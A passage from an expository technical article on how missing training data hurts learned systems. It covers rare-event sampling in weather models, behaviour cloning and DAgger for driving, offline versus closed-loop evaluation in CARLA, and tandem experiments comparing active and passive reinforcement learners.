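### Generating extremes that nobody has recorded

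One way to fill such a gap is to simulate the missing events and add them to the training data. A neural network could generate many years of artificial weather with little compute, but it may have the same gaps as its own training data. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) uses a network to study how often hurricanes form. The paper sets its target intensity at only 975 hPa because the coarse training data underrepresent storms of Category 3 and above.

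*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a network to guide PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, to estimate how often extreme heat waves occur in it over France and the US Midwest. The method has four steps.

1. Start 400 PlaSim simulations in early July.
2. At regular intervals, use the network to forecast which simulations are heading for a heat wave in August.
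3. Duplicate the promising simulations and stop some of the others.
4. Count each duplicate for less in the final tally, so that copying does not inflate the probability of a heat wave.

PlaSim, the physics-based model, generates all the weather, and the network only helps decide which simulations to continue. With 400 simulations, this method gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. Running PlaSim 400 times without guidance gave accurate frequencies only for events up to about as rare as once in 50 years. Running the network by itself 50,000 times gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves expected about once a decade, though the network ranked simulations well enough to guide PlaSim.

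The test treated PlaSim as the truth, so the answers could be checked against 50,000 ordinary simulations. The test doesn't show how often such heat waves would occur in the real atmosphere. If PlaSim simulates dry soil badly, for example, the method will reproduce that error.

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from a real storm and looks for a small change that would have made it much worse. The storm was Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. The researchers used NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations and adds learned corrections, to try to turn Fiona towards the US East Coast, where Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. Their program repeatedly adjusted the atmosphere two days before the target time, with a penalty for large changes. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated Fiona turned west and reached a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa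 for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane rather than to the hurricane itself.

The altered Fiona shows what might happen, but the method doesn't estimate how likely it is. Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none produced anything close to it. They consider the model's grid a major weakness because it was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. When they ran the same starting conditions on a finer grid, the storm was somewhat weaker, at 929 hPa.

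A network trained on such storms would learn the simulator's version of an extreme, including its errors. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations more promising than purely generative models for this purpose. But each training sample covers the whole globe, so researchers would still have to fit an artificial cyclone into realistic weather everywhere else without causing unphysical forecasts.

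## Driving models trained on recordings of good drivers

A driving model's steering changes where the car goes and which images its camera captures next. A small mistake can therefore take the car into a position that nobody recorded, even on a road that the training data covered thoroughly.

The simplest way to train a driving model is *behaviour cloning*. A computer records camera images and steering while someone drives, and a network then learns to predict the steering from each image. Researchers can test the network *offline*, by comparing its predictions with what a person did in held-out recordings, or with *closed-loop evaluation*, in which the model's own actions determine what it sees next.

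A skilled driver stays close to the centre of her lane, so her log has hardly any images taken from the edge of the road and hardly any examples of steering back from there. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes this problem with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Its trainer drove down the middle of the road, so the training data included no situations that required recovery, although the network might well stray when it drove by itself. Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning* reports that an ALVINN policy did drift towards the side of the road, where nobody had collected data.

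### A 1% chance per step

Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that takes the car outside the recorded conditions. The chance that the car is still within them after 100 steps is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of drives leave them within 100 steps. At five steering decisions a second, 100 steps take 20 seconds. After a minute, about 95% of drives have left the recorded conditions.

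A test on held-out recordings would show a 1% error rate however long the drives were, because every test image shows the car where the human driver had steered it. If the model steers wrongly on image 40, image 41 still shows the car in the middle of the lane, so the mistake doesn't carry over.

A car that leaves the recorded conditions won't necessarily crash, since the model may happen to steer back. But nothing in the model's training makes this likely, and it is probably more prone to a second mistake than it was to the first, because its position is now unfamiliar.

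### ALVINN's shifted images

Pomerleau's remedy was to make the missing images from the ones he had. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which a person drove the van for about five minutes at 4 miles an hour. The program made 14 altered copies of each camera image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off course.

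The program also had to work out the right steering for each copy. It assumed that the van should head for the point the person was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. If a copy shows the van 1 metre too far to the right and that point is 10 metres ahead on a straight road, the van should aim about 6 degrees to the left.

With this training, ALVINN drove on several kinds of road at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau could supply the missing examples without any new driving because he knew the camera's position relative to the ground and had a reasonable rule for steering back.

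Shifting the images does not fill other gaps in the training data. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left, because it had relied on the ditch more than on the road. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* adds that a four-minute training run includes few or no passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared. The remedy was again to model what the missing scenes would look like, so someone had to think of those scenes first.

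### Error that grows with the square of the distance

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage compounding mistakes can do. Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If the model disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, then

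$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, since the probability of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the steps after that mistake, because the model may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the drive and can incur the maximum penalty at up to $T$ steps.

The table compares two extreme cases, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a penalty of 1 for each wrong action. In one, the car gets back on course immediately after every mistake, and in the other, every action after the first mistake is also wrong.

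| Steps | Wrong actions, immediate recovery | Wrong actions, no recovery | Limit on extra cost, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of wrong actions in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second, even though both models have the same validation loss.

The bound describes the worst case, and copying often does better. Foster, Block and Misra re-examine whether plain copying must suffer this quadratic growth in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall from the expert's performance did not grow with the horizon when they kept total reward on a fixed scale. This doesn't contradict the bound, which treats $\epsilon$ as fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn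 from, so $\epsilon$ can fall as $T$ grows, provided the model can keep getting closer to the expert.

### Letting the learner drive while the teacher corrects it

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing states by letting the model make its mistakes.

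1. The teacher drives, and the program records each state and the teacher's action.
2. The program trains a policy on all the data so far.
3. The policy drives, and the program records the states it reaches.
4. For each of these states, the teacher gives the action she would have taken. The program stores her answer but doesn't carry it out.
5. The program adds the new examples to the old ones and returns to step 2.
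6. After $N$ rounds, the researchers keep the policy that does best on the states it reaches itself.

If a policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next data set includes views from the edge and the correct way back. The archive comes to hold data from a mixture of policies, and each new policy can add states that the teacher's own driving would never have reached.

The researchers tried this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples, and the learner was a simple linear formula that turned a small version of the screen into a steering command. More laps by the human expert didn't improve a model that only copied her, because her laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after 15. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports that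 plain copying with the same number of examples failed three or four times a lap, and that its error on held-out data was close to its training error, so overfitting did not cause the failures.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Models that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, where the planner had never been. Models trained with DAgger got stuck there too at first, but the planner then supplied the right action and later models learned to get free.

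DAgger also has a better guarantee if one wrong action is cheap to undo. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, and let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate on the states that the *model* visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

If a good driver can always get the car back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$. On a mountain road where one wrong turn sends the car over the edge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost again grows quadratically.

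Ross and colleagues prove that, with a suitable loss function and learning method, one of DAgger's policies comes close to this linear bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. In this bound, $\epsilon$ is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so the guarantee is only useful if some policy of the chosen type can imitate the teacher well in those states. Bagnell describes a drone that learned with DAgger to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. Its remaining crashes often happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More corrections would not have solved this problem, because the drone had no memory of trees outside its view.

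An unfinished model can crash in a video game without harming anyone, but on a real road it may hit someone before the teacher can correct it. Injecting noise is a safer way to record recoveries. The teacher drives while a program occasionally nudges the steering, and the log includes her corrections. However, the nudges have to resemble the mistakes the model will later make, and nobody knows those in advance.

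### Eighty hours in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a model's offline error predicts its driving. In CARLA, a driving simulator with two towns, they recorded 80 hours of driving by an automated expert with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Three cameras filmed the road, one facing forward and one turned 30 degrees to each side. A program disturbed the expert's steering in 10% of the data.

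The researchers trained 45 networks to predict steering. The networks differed in size, training method and amount of data, from 12 minutes to the full 80 hours. At up to 11 stages of training, the researchers measured each network's offline error and then had it attempt 25 trips in closed loop. The expert still controlled the speed, so the trips tested only steering. The main results come from the second town, in weather that the training data didn't include.

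With the usual setup of a forward camera and average squared error, the correlation between error and success rate was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign, since lower error should go with more success). If both quantities were normally distributed, the network with the lower error would be the better driver in about 63% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two networks had the same squared error in the second town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair, with similar errors in the first town, one network crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed usually turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

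### Missing images and badly weighted mistakes

Offline error could be a poor guide because the validation recordings lack the states in which models fail, or because the recordings contain the important mistakes but the average gives them too little weight. Codevilla and colleagues tested these explanations separately by first changing the validation data while keeping the error measure fixed, and then changing the measure while keeping the data fixed.

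| Validation images | Error measure | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera, no noise | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with noise | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Three cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Forward camera, no noise | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera, no noise | Thresholded relative error | 0.64 |
| Forward camera, no noise | Left, straight or right | 0.65 |

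The first three rows show the effect of missing states. A side camera gives roughly the view from a car that has turned 30 degrees off course, and noise puts the expert in positions it would normally avoid. A network that predicts steering well from such images is probably better at recovering when it drives.

The other rows show the effect of the measure. Squaring makes one miss of 10 degrees count as much as a hundred misses of 1 degree, so which network looks better can depend on a few images. Absolute error reduces their influence. The last measure depends only on whether the network chose left, straight or right, so small wobbles don't affect it.

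The thresholded relative error is the share of images in which the predicted steering angle is off by more than a set fraction of the correct angle. With a threshold of 10%, even good networks missed on about nine images in ten, because the correct angle on a straight road is close to zero and almost any error exceeds the threshold. Networks therefore probably differ mostly in how they handle turns, where many of the crashes began. Selecting by this measure identified the best driver from small groups of networks in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 6 for squared error.

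The researchers also tried adding up errors over successive images, with more weight at higher speeds, but to their surprise this did not correlate better with success than plain absolute error. They tried it because errors in the same direction accumulate, which an average does not show. For example, a car that points 1 degree away from the direction of the road at 35 kilometres an hour moves sideways by about 17 centimetres a second. If the error alternates between left and right every second, the car wobbles harmlessly. If it is always to the left, the car is 1.7 metres off course after ten seconds, even though the average absolute error is the same.

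Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and better images helped more than better measures. The comparison is imperfect because the rows don't all describe the same networks. The researchers calculated each measure's correlation using only the better half of the networks according to that measure.

The racing game gives cleaner evidence about states missing from training. Plain copying and DAgger used the same kind of learner and the same loss, but their examples came from different states. That difference was enough for DAgger to reduce falls from several per lap to almost none.

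Codevilla and colleagues found a much less clear benefit from including recoveries in training. Networks trained with only the forward camera and no added noise completed 1 of 25 trips in the second town. They completed 5 with noise, 2 with the side cameras, and 1 with both. These numbers are too small to rank the options, but they provide no evidence that recovery images alone were enough to prepare a network for a new town.

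An average over real recordings can also hide mistakes that the data do contain. The same researchers tested three existing networks on dashboard videos, where each had to predict whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The weakest was right 78% of the time and the strongest 83%. On turns alone, they were right 32% and 51% of the time. The recordings contain a few turns, so reporting accuracy on turns separately is enough to reveal the difference.

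### Newer metrics on harder routes

The 2018 tests were simple by current standards. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison in CARLA on 36 longer routes, with 82 versions of a model that controlled both steering and speed. They also used a stricter measure of success, the *Driving Score*:

$$DS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i.$$

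Here $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and $P_i$ is a factor that falls below 1 when the car commits infractions, such as hitting something or running a red light. Suppose a car completes one route with a collision that halves its score, and 80% of another with no infractions. Its Driving Score is $(50 + 80)/2 = 65$. Its success rate is 50%, because only the route with the collision counts as a success.

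The measures that had done best in 2018 now did worse. The correlation with the Driving Score was 0.56 for the thresholded relative error and 0.22 for the choice between left, straight and right. The change from success rate to Driving Score may explain part of this drop. Either way, a correlation found in one town with one kind of test is weak evidence that the same measure will be reliable elsewhere.

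Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors on images where the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and calculate the variance $u_i$ of its predictions. The new measure is

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t} \beta_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[u_i^{\gamma}\,\mathcal{L}_t(i)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t(i)$ is the error on image $i$ by an ordinary measure $t$, $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights $\beta_t$ combine several measures. If $\gamma = 1$ and the variance is nine times higher at a junction than on a straight road, an equal error counts nine times as much at the junction.

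This raised the correlation to 0.69, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier measure. It rose to 0.80 when the researchers compared separately trained models instead of switching off parts of a single model. They optimised the weights $\beta_t$, which may account for part of the gain. The 82 versions also probably varied more in quality than the serious candidates a developer would compare, because some were made by switching off 10% to 30% of a network while it drove, and a correlation is usually weaker within a narrower range.

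On small real vehicles, the uncertainty-weighted error again did well in short indoor tests with traffic lights and toy robots crossing the path. On a longer outdoor route, it was competitive, but the plain absolute error in steering and throttle correlated better with the Driving Score.

These results show that offline scores carry some useful information about driving. A log of ordinary driving contains evidence about a model's driving that squared error misses, and a better measure can recover some of it with little effort and no risk of a crash. A developer with hundreds of candidate models could reasonably use such a measure to decide which to test first.

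Like any reweighting, the new measure can't count errors in situations missing from the log, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. High uncertainty may still identify models that would do badly in unfamiliar places, which could be one reason the method works, but low uncertainty is weak evidence of safety. The weather models trained without strong cyclones made almost the same wrong forecast. The researchers could calculate the correlation of 0.69 only after letting all 82 models drive.

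### Closed-loop testing today

Researchers run most closed-loop tests of driving models in simulators. In CARLA's standard tests, a model drives whole routes, and the results list different kinds of failure separately, such as hitting another vehicle, leaving the assigned lane or standing still for more than 180 seconds. Listing them separately makes it easier to notice one dangerous habit in a model with a good average.

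Aich and colleagues also describe NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates only a short stretch of each real recording to check whether the planned path would cause a collision and whether the car would make progress. The other road users don't react to the car. NAVSIM can therefore use real camera images on a large scale, but it can't show how a small error builds up over several minutes or how a driver behind would respond to sudden braking. Aich and colleagues, whose own measure competes with NAVSIM's score, report that the score correlated less well with driving in CARLA than it had in its original setting.

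Some offline tests are still easy to pass, even for a model that could not drive safely. Aich and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple model without vision was competitive on an offline driving leaderboard. In uneventful traffic, the car's current speed and direction are often enough to predict where a person will drive in the next few seconds, but a model without vision would not brake for a child in the road.

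Researchers can simulate a child stepping into the road as often as they like, and some teams generate dangerous scenes to test their models. But the test covers only scenes that someone has programmed or generated, and the simulated cars and pedestrians may not behave like real ones. The CARLA simulator also simplifies friction and momentum and omits potholes and brick roads, so Aich and colleagues ran their models outdoors on a modified toy truck.

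## Agents that learn only from another agent's experience

A network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving differs from the driver in many ways, so if it drives badly, we can't easily tell how much of the problem comes from someone else having chosen the actions. A cleaner test gives two similar learners the same experience but lets only one of them choose the actions. Psychologists ran such a test with kittens long before anyone tried it with programs.

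### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020, *Rediscovering Richard Held*). Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden showed no sign of it.

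In a follow-up experiment, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. This makes it unlikely that riding had simply made them timid or slow to move.

Other researchers found the carousel result hard to replicate, and one group suspected that the riding kittens had paid less attention. That group gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others operate a go-cart by lifting their heads. These more attentive kittens could judge depth without having walked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that the riding kittens saw normally but hadn't yet learned to connect what they saw with their own movements. The kitten experiments therefore leave it unclear whether a learner needs to control its own movements. Programs allow a stricter comparison,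 because researchers can give two of them the same design and the same data.

### Two networks and one player

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two neural networks, one active and one passive, to play Atari video games in a design they called "tandem". The active network played and stored its experience. Both networks trained on the same batches of that experience in the same order. They differed only in their random starting values and in which of them chose the moves. The passive network played test games but did not train on them.

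The networks learned *action values*. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. A network that knows these values can play by choosing the action with the highest one. To learn them, it repeatedly moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is *bootstrapping*, because the network uses its own estimate for the next state as part of the target for the current one. The archive supplies $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including actions that nobody tried there.

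Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play well from the same data that taught its partner to do so. The main exceptions were easy games such as Pong, which has only three actions and in which a wrong one often does little harm.

The two networks usually gave similar values to the actions the active one typically took, but they agreed much less about the other actions. After 100 million steps of training, they rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average across the games. Many of those differences may not affect the score, but a few bad moves can lose a game. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates kept growing.

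Ostrovski and colleagues used a "forked" experiment to test whether the passive network did badly just because of an unlucky start. They trained one agent normally and then made an exact copy of it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to train on the original's games. At the moment of the fork, the copy played exactly as well as the original, and the data came from the policy they shared. Even so, the copy's play soon got much worse in all but the easiest games.

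A skilled player rarely makes bad moves, so its games provide little information about the value of those moves. The copy had learned their values from mistakes made earlier in its training, but the new data did little to keep those estimates stable. As training changed the network, the estimates could drift until a bad move had the highest estimated value.

### Testing three suspected causes

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap between the active and passive networks. Bootstrapping might spread errors from one state to another. The data might include too few of the actions the active network rejected. Or the networks might generalise badly from familiar actions to unfamiliar ones. This last problem comes from *function approximation*, the use of a formula with adjustable parameters instead of a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

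One experiment tested the role of bootstrapping by calculating the passive network's training targets from the active network's values instead of its own, so that both networks received the same targets as well as the same data. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active network, but it still played badly in all but the easiest games.

They then removed bootstrapping and trained the forked copy only to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded move, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its average prediction error fell, but its play collapsed. A copy restarted from random values also learned to predict the rewards well, but never played better than chance. So bootstrapping makes the problem worse but isn't needed to cause it.

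This is a particularly clear example of a misleadingly low error. The frozen player's games came from a fixed policy, so the validation loss on more of those games would probably have been low too. But the network chooses a move by comparing its estimates for all the available moves, and the validation loss hardly tests the estimates for moves that the frozen player avoided.

For the data, the researchers changed how the active network played or what the passive one could learn from.

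| Change | Effect on the passive learner |
|---|---|
| Active network makes more random moves | Gap shrinks substantially |
| Game sometimes ignores a move and repeats the last one | Little effect |
| Larger store of past experience | Gap grows more slowly but is still large in the end |
| 10–20% of training data from the learner's own play | Gap shrinks substantially |
| 50% from its own play | Gap disappears |

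Random moves help the passive network because they show what happens after actions that the active network would otherwise not take. But they make the active network play worse in games that need precise control, so Ostrovski and colleagues measured the passive network's score as a fraction of the active network's. In the forked version, the active network had already stopped learning, so they could compare scores directly, and more random moves again helped.

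Randomness in the game didn't have this effect. When the game repeats an earlier move, the player ends up in slightly different situations but doesn't try actions it would otherwise avoid. This suggests that the passive network needed records of different choices rather than just more varied games.

In another version of the forked experiment, the copy trained on a fixed store of data from the original's last million steps of learning. Its play declined more slowly than when it trained on an unlimited supply of games from the frozen player. The fixed store was smaller, but its data came from many slightly different policies.

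The evidence on function approximation is less direct. The researchers let the passive network share some of its five layers with the active network and train only the rest. The passive network played better the more layers it shared, and it did as well as the active network when it trained only the last layer. In another test, they trained the passive network to match the active network's values for every action. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games, although the recorded states were the same. These values give the passive network information that the recorded moves alone don't contain.

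The passive network got worse when it trained more often on the same data, so too little training doesn't explain its failure. Ostrovski and colleagues also varied the width and depth of the networks, but they describe the results in opposite ways in the main text and the appendix, so it's hard to draw a conclusion from those results.

The data and the networks' generalisation seem to cause the problem together. If the data included enough of every relevant action, the networks would have little need to generalise. Training a network on data about one action can also change its estimate for an untried action, which would not happen with a table.

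### How acting corrects an overestimate

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup use the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic values a learner gives to combinations of state and action missing from its data. They also ran an earlier form of the paired experiment with a simulated one-legged robot. Both learners trained on the same store of experience, but the one that didn't choose the actions did much worse in every trial.

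Extrapolation errors can be harmful even if they are as often too low as too high. Suppose an agent has one familiar action, which it correctly values at 10, and five untried actions that are each worth 6. Its estimate for each untried action is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low, so each estimate is either 11 or 1. Unless all five are too low, which happens one time in 32, the agent chooses an untried action and gets 6 instead of 10.

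An agent that can act will soon find its mistake. It tries an action that it values at 11, receives 6, and lowers its estimate. After at most five such corrections, it returns to the familiar action. A passive learner has the same wrong estimates but never receives the 6 that would correct them. Bootstrapping also spreads the error to familiar actions. If a recorded move with no immediate reward leads to this state, and the discount factor is 0.9, the move's target becomes $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$ instead of 9.

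Acting corrects an agent's overestimates fairly reliably, but it corrects underestimates only if the agent explores. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest estimated value can stop trying one it underestimates, so the mistake lasts. This is the hot stove effect, and it is why agents in training usually make some random moves.

The tandem results fit this account. A learner's own play contains the actions it currently overrates, which may differ from those another learner overrates. This may be why a modest share of its own games helped so much. DAgger also collects data from the learner's own mistakes, but a teacher supplies the right action, whereas here the game's rewards provide the correction.

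### Pessimism and what it gives up

An agent that can't try actions can't correct its overestimates of their value that way. Offline reinforcement learning can address this with *pessimism*, which means giving low values to actions that the data don't support, or avoiding those actions altogether.

Fujimoto and colleagues developed batch-constrained Q-learning. One network learns which actions are typical in each recorded state and generates similar ones. Another network can adjust them slightly. The agent then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. It estimates future values with two value networks, giving more weight to the lower estimate. This makes the agent less likely to choose actions that lead to states where the two estimates differ.

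Fujimoto and colleagues prove that an agent using a simplified version of their method will do at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any state in the archive. The proof requires a finite number of states and an environment in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent can do better than the earlier policy by combining parts of different runs. If one courier knows the fastest way to the bridge and another knows the fastest way from there, a program could learn the whole route from their logs, though neither has driven all of it.

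Other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ measures the learner's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the learner is. In the example with six actions, suppose the penalty is 5 for each untried action and 0 for the familiar one. The untried actions now score 6 or −4, so the learner correctly chooses the familiar action.

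But suppose one untried action is worth 14, and the agent estimates this correctly. The penalty lowers the action's score to 9, so the agent still chooses the familiar action, loses 4 every time, and never discovers its mistake. Pessimism would similarly keep the delivery firm's vans on road A on ordinary days, whether or not road B is faster.

A smaller penalty would avoid some of these losses but give less protection. With a penalty of 0.5, an action wrongly valued at 11 would get 10.5 and still score higher than the familiar one. To choose the penalty, someone has to judge how wrong the estimates could be where there are no data. The uncertainty measure may also fail there. The cyclone models trained without strong storms almost all made the same wrong forecast, so a penalty based on their disagreement would have been small.

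Pessimism is most useful when a bad action would do serious harm and the recorded policy is already good, as may be the case in a hospital. It lets the agent improve on past decisions within the range of what people have tried. It doesn't fill the gaps in the recorded data, and an agent that keeps to familiar actions will leave most of those gaps in any data it later collects.

### Agents that train in a learned model

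An agent can also learn a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to, and then practise in that model instead of the real environment. The way a robot's arm moves doesn't depend on who is controlling it, so this approach might seem to suit passive learning. Chen and colleagues, who also ran the maze experiment, tested this on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, handling objects and simple games. They used DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on experience generated by that model.

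One study compared three agents. The active agent collected its own data, the tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order, and the passive agent had the active agent's complete archive from the start. The tandem and passive agents usually did worse than the active agent, though not in every task. In a version of Space Invaders, the passive agent solved the task and learned faster than the active one, probably because it had examples of good play from the beginning.

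In the maze, only the active agent learned to reach the goal. Places along its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the archive, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. At one point, the passive agent's model produced a blurred image of the ball near the goal while the real ball was far away. The policy had learned to act on imagined experience, so this kind of error could lead it further from the places in the archive.

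In another test, the tandem agent received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step and learned only the policy. It came close to the active agent in one hopping task but remained well behind in a task with a four-legged robot, so having to learn its own model was not the only problem. A model that is accurate enough for one policy may still have errors that another policy learns to exploit.

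Chen and colleagues also split the active agent's archive into an early half, with much poor play, and a late half, with mostly good play. Passive agents trained only on the late half generally did worse than those trained on an equally large mixture of both, because the good runs were too much alike. Agents trained on the mixture usually did better than those trained only on the early half too, except in the maze, where they ended up doing worse. The active agent had already learned to solve the maze by the end of the early half, so adding later runs may have reduced the variety.

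The next experiment used data from an agent rewarded only for visiting places where several learned models disagreed. Passive agents trained on this exploration data generally did better than the active agent trained alongside the data collection, and sometimes matched an active agent trained for the task in the usual way. A separate exploration policy also chose the data for the first of these active agents, so the policy being tested had no direct chance to correct its own mistakes. The comparison with the second is therefore more informative. On two difficult tasks, running on four legs and picking up an object, pure exploration data led to much lower scores than ordinary task data because so much of it was irrelevant to the task.

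Mixing exploration rewards with task rewards worked better in the difficult tasks. The best weight on exploration was 50% for the running task and 90% for the object task.

Finally, the researchers let passive agents collect some of their own data. When this made up about 10% of the total, it was usually enough for them to match the active agent. With 1%, training was sometimes unstable, and in a few tasks the agents did worse than with none.

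They also tested collecting data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, the agent ran four test episodes, and the program compared the world model's error on those episodes with its error on the archive. If the test error was more than 1.35 times the archive error, the agent collected another 2,000 steps. Across the 31 tasks, this added an average of 5.67% to the archive, ranging from nothing to about 20%, and did about as well as the fixed 10%.

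The 5.67% doesn't include the test episodes. In the maze, an episode lasts 500 steps, so four of them are as long as one round of data collection. The method therefore saves less interaction once the test episodes are counted, and it still requires letting the agent act. But it does compare errors in the right places, because the test episodes come from the agent's own policy.

### Logs from a whole training run

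Some passive learners do very well. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi used the complete experience of a DQN agent (an earlier program of the same family as the tandem networks) as it learned each of 60 Atari games. Newer algorithms trained only on these logs outperformed the fully trained DQN agent. In a smaller test, a random 10% of the data was enough for good results on most of the games, but 1% was not.

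A log of a whole training run includes the agent's clumsy early games as well as its skilled later ones, so it shows what happens after many actions that a good player would avoid. The tandem networks trained on only the most recent million steps at any time. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this difference in data explains the different results. Their test with larger stores only partly supported this, since the passive network still fell well behind in the end.

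The choice of algorithm may also explain some of the difference. Ostrovski and colleagues tried QR-DQN, one of the newer algorithms, as the passive learner in four games. It matched the active network in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but was worse or less stable than the usual passive network in the other two.

The two studies also measure success differently. The tandem experiment compares two learners that use the same algorithm, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compare newer algorithms with an older one. A newer algorithm trained on the old agent's log could beat that agent and still do worse than if it had played for itself. Agarwal and colleagues also used test games to decide when to stop training, which someone with only a log couldn't do. This could make a considerable difference for learners whose play gets worse with further training.

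Logs from a single policy gave much worse results. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms trained on such logs from several Atari games did worse than the policy that produced the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning did better than the other methods. The weak results from single-policy logs support the view that variety in the data matters, as does the benefit Chen and colleagues found from mixing good and bad play.

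However, Fujimoto and colleagues also gave a passive learner all the experience from a robot's training run, which included extra random movement for variety, and it still did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The robot could choose from a continuous range of movements, whereas an Atari player has at most 18 actions, so a million steps probably covered a much smaller share of what the robot could do.

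So no fixed size or degree of variety makes a log sufficient. Like concentrability, the requirement depends on which policies the learner might adopt. If a log covers everything those policies would do, a passive learner may need no experience of its own. But nobody knows which policy the learner will adopt until training ends, and by then it may be too late to collect the missing data.

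## Robots and learned simulators that supply their own training data

A robot that keeps working can also keep collecting data, so a gap in its archive need not be permanent. But the policy it has already learned determines what it collects next. The same recordings often train a world model, the kind of learned simulator that DreamerV3 practised in. In the general form that Wang and colleagues give, a world model condenses the observations and actions so far, $h_t$, into an internal state $z_t$, and then predicts the next state and observation from $z_t$ and an action $a_t$:

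$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t), \qquad (z_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid z_t, a_t).$$

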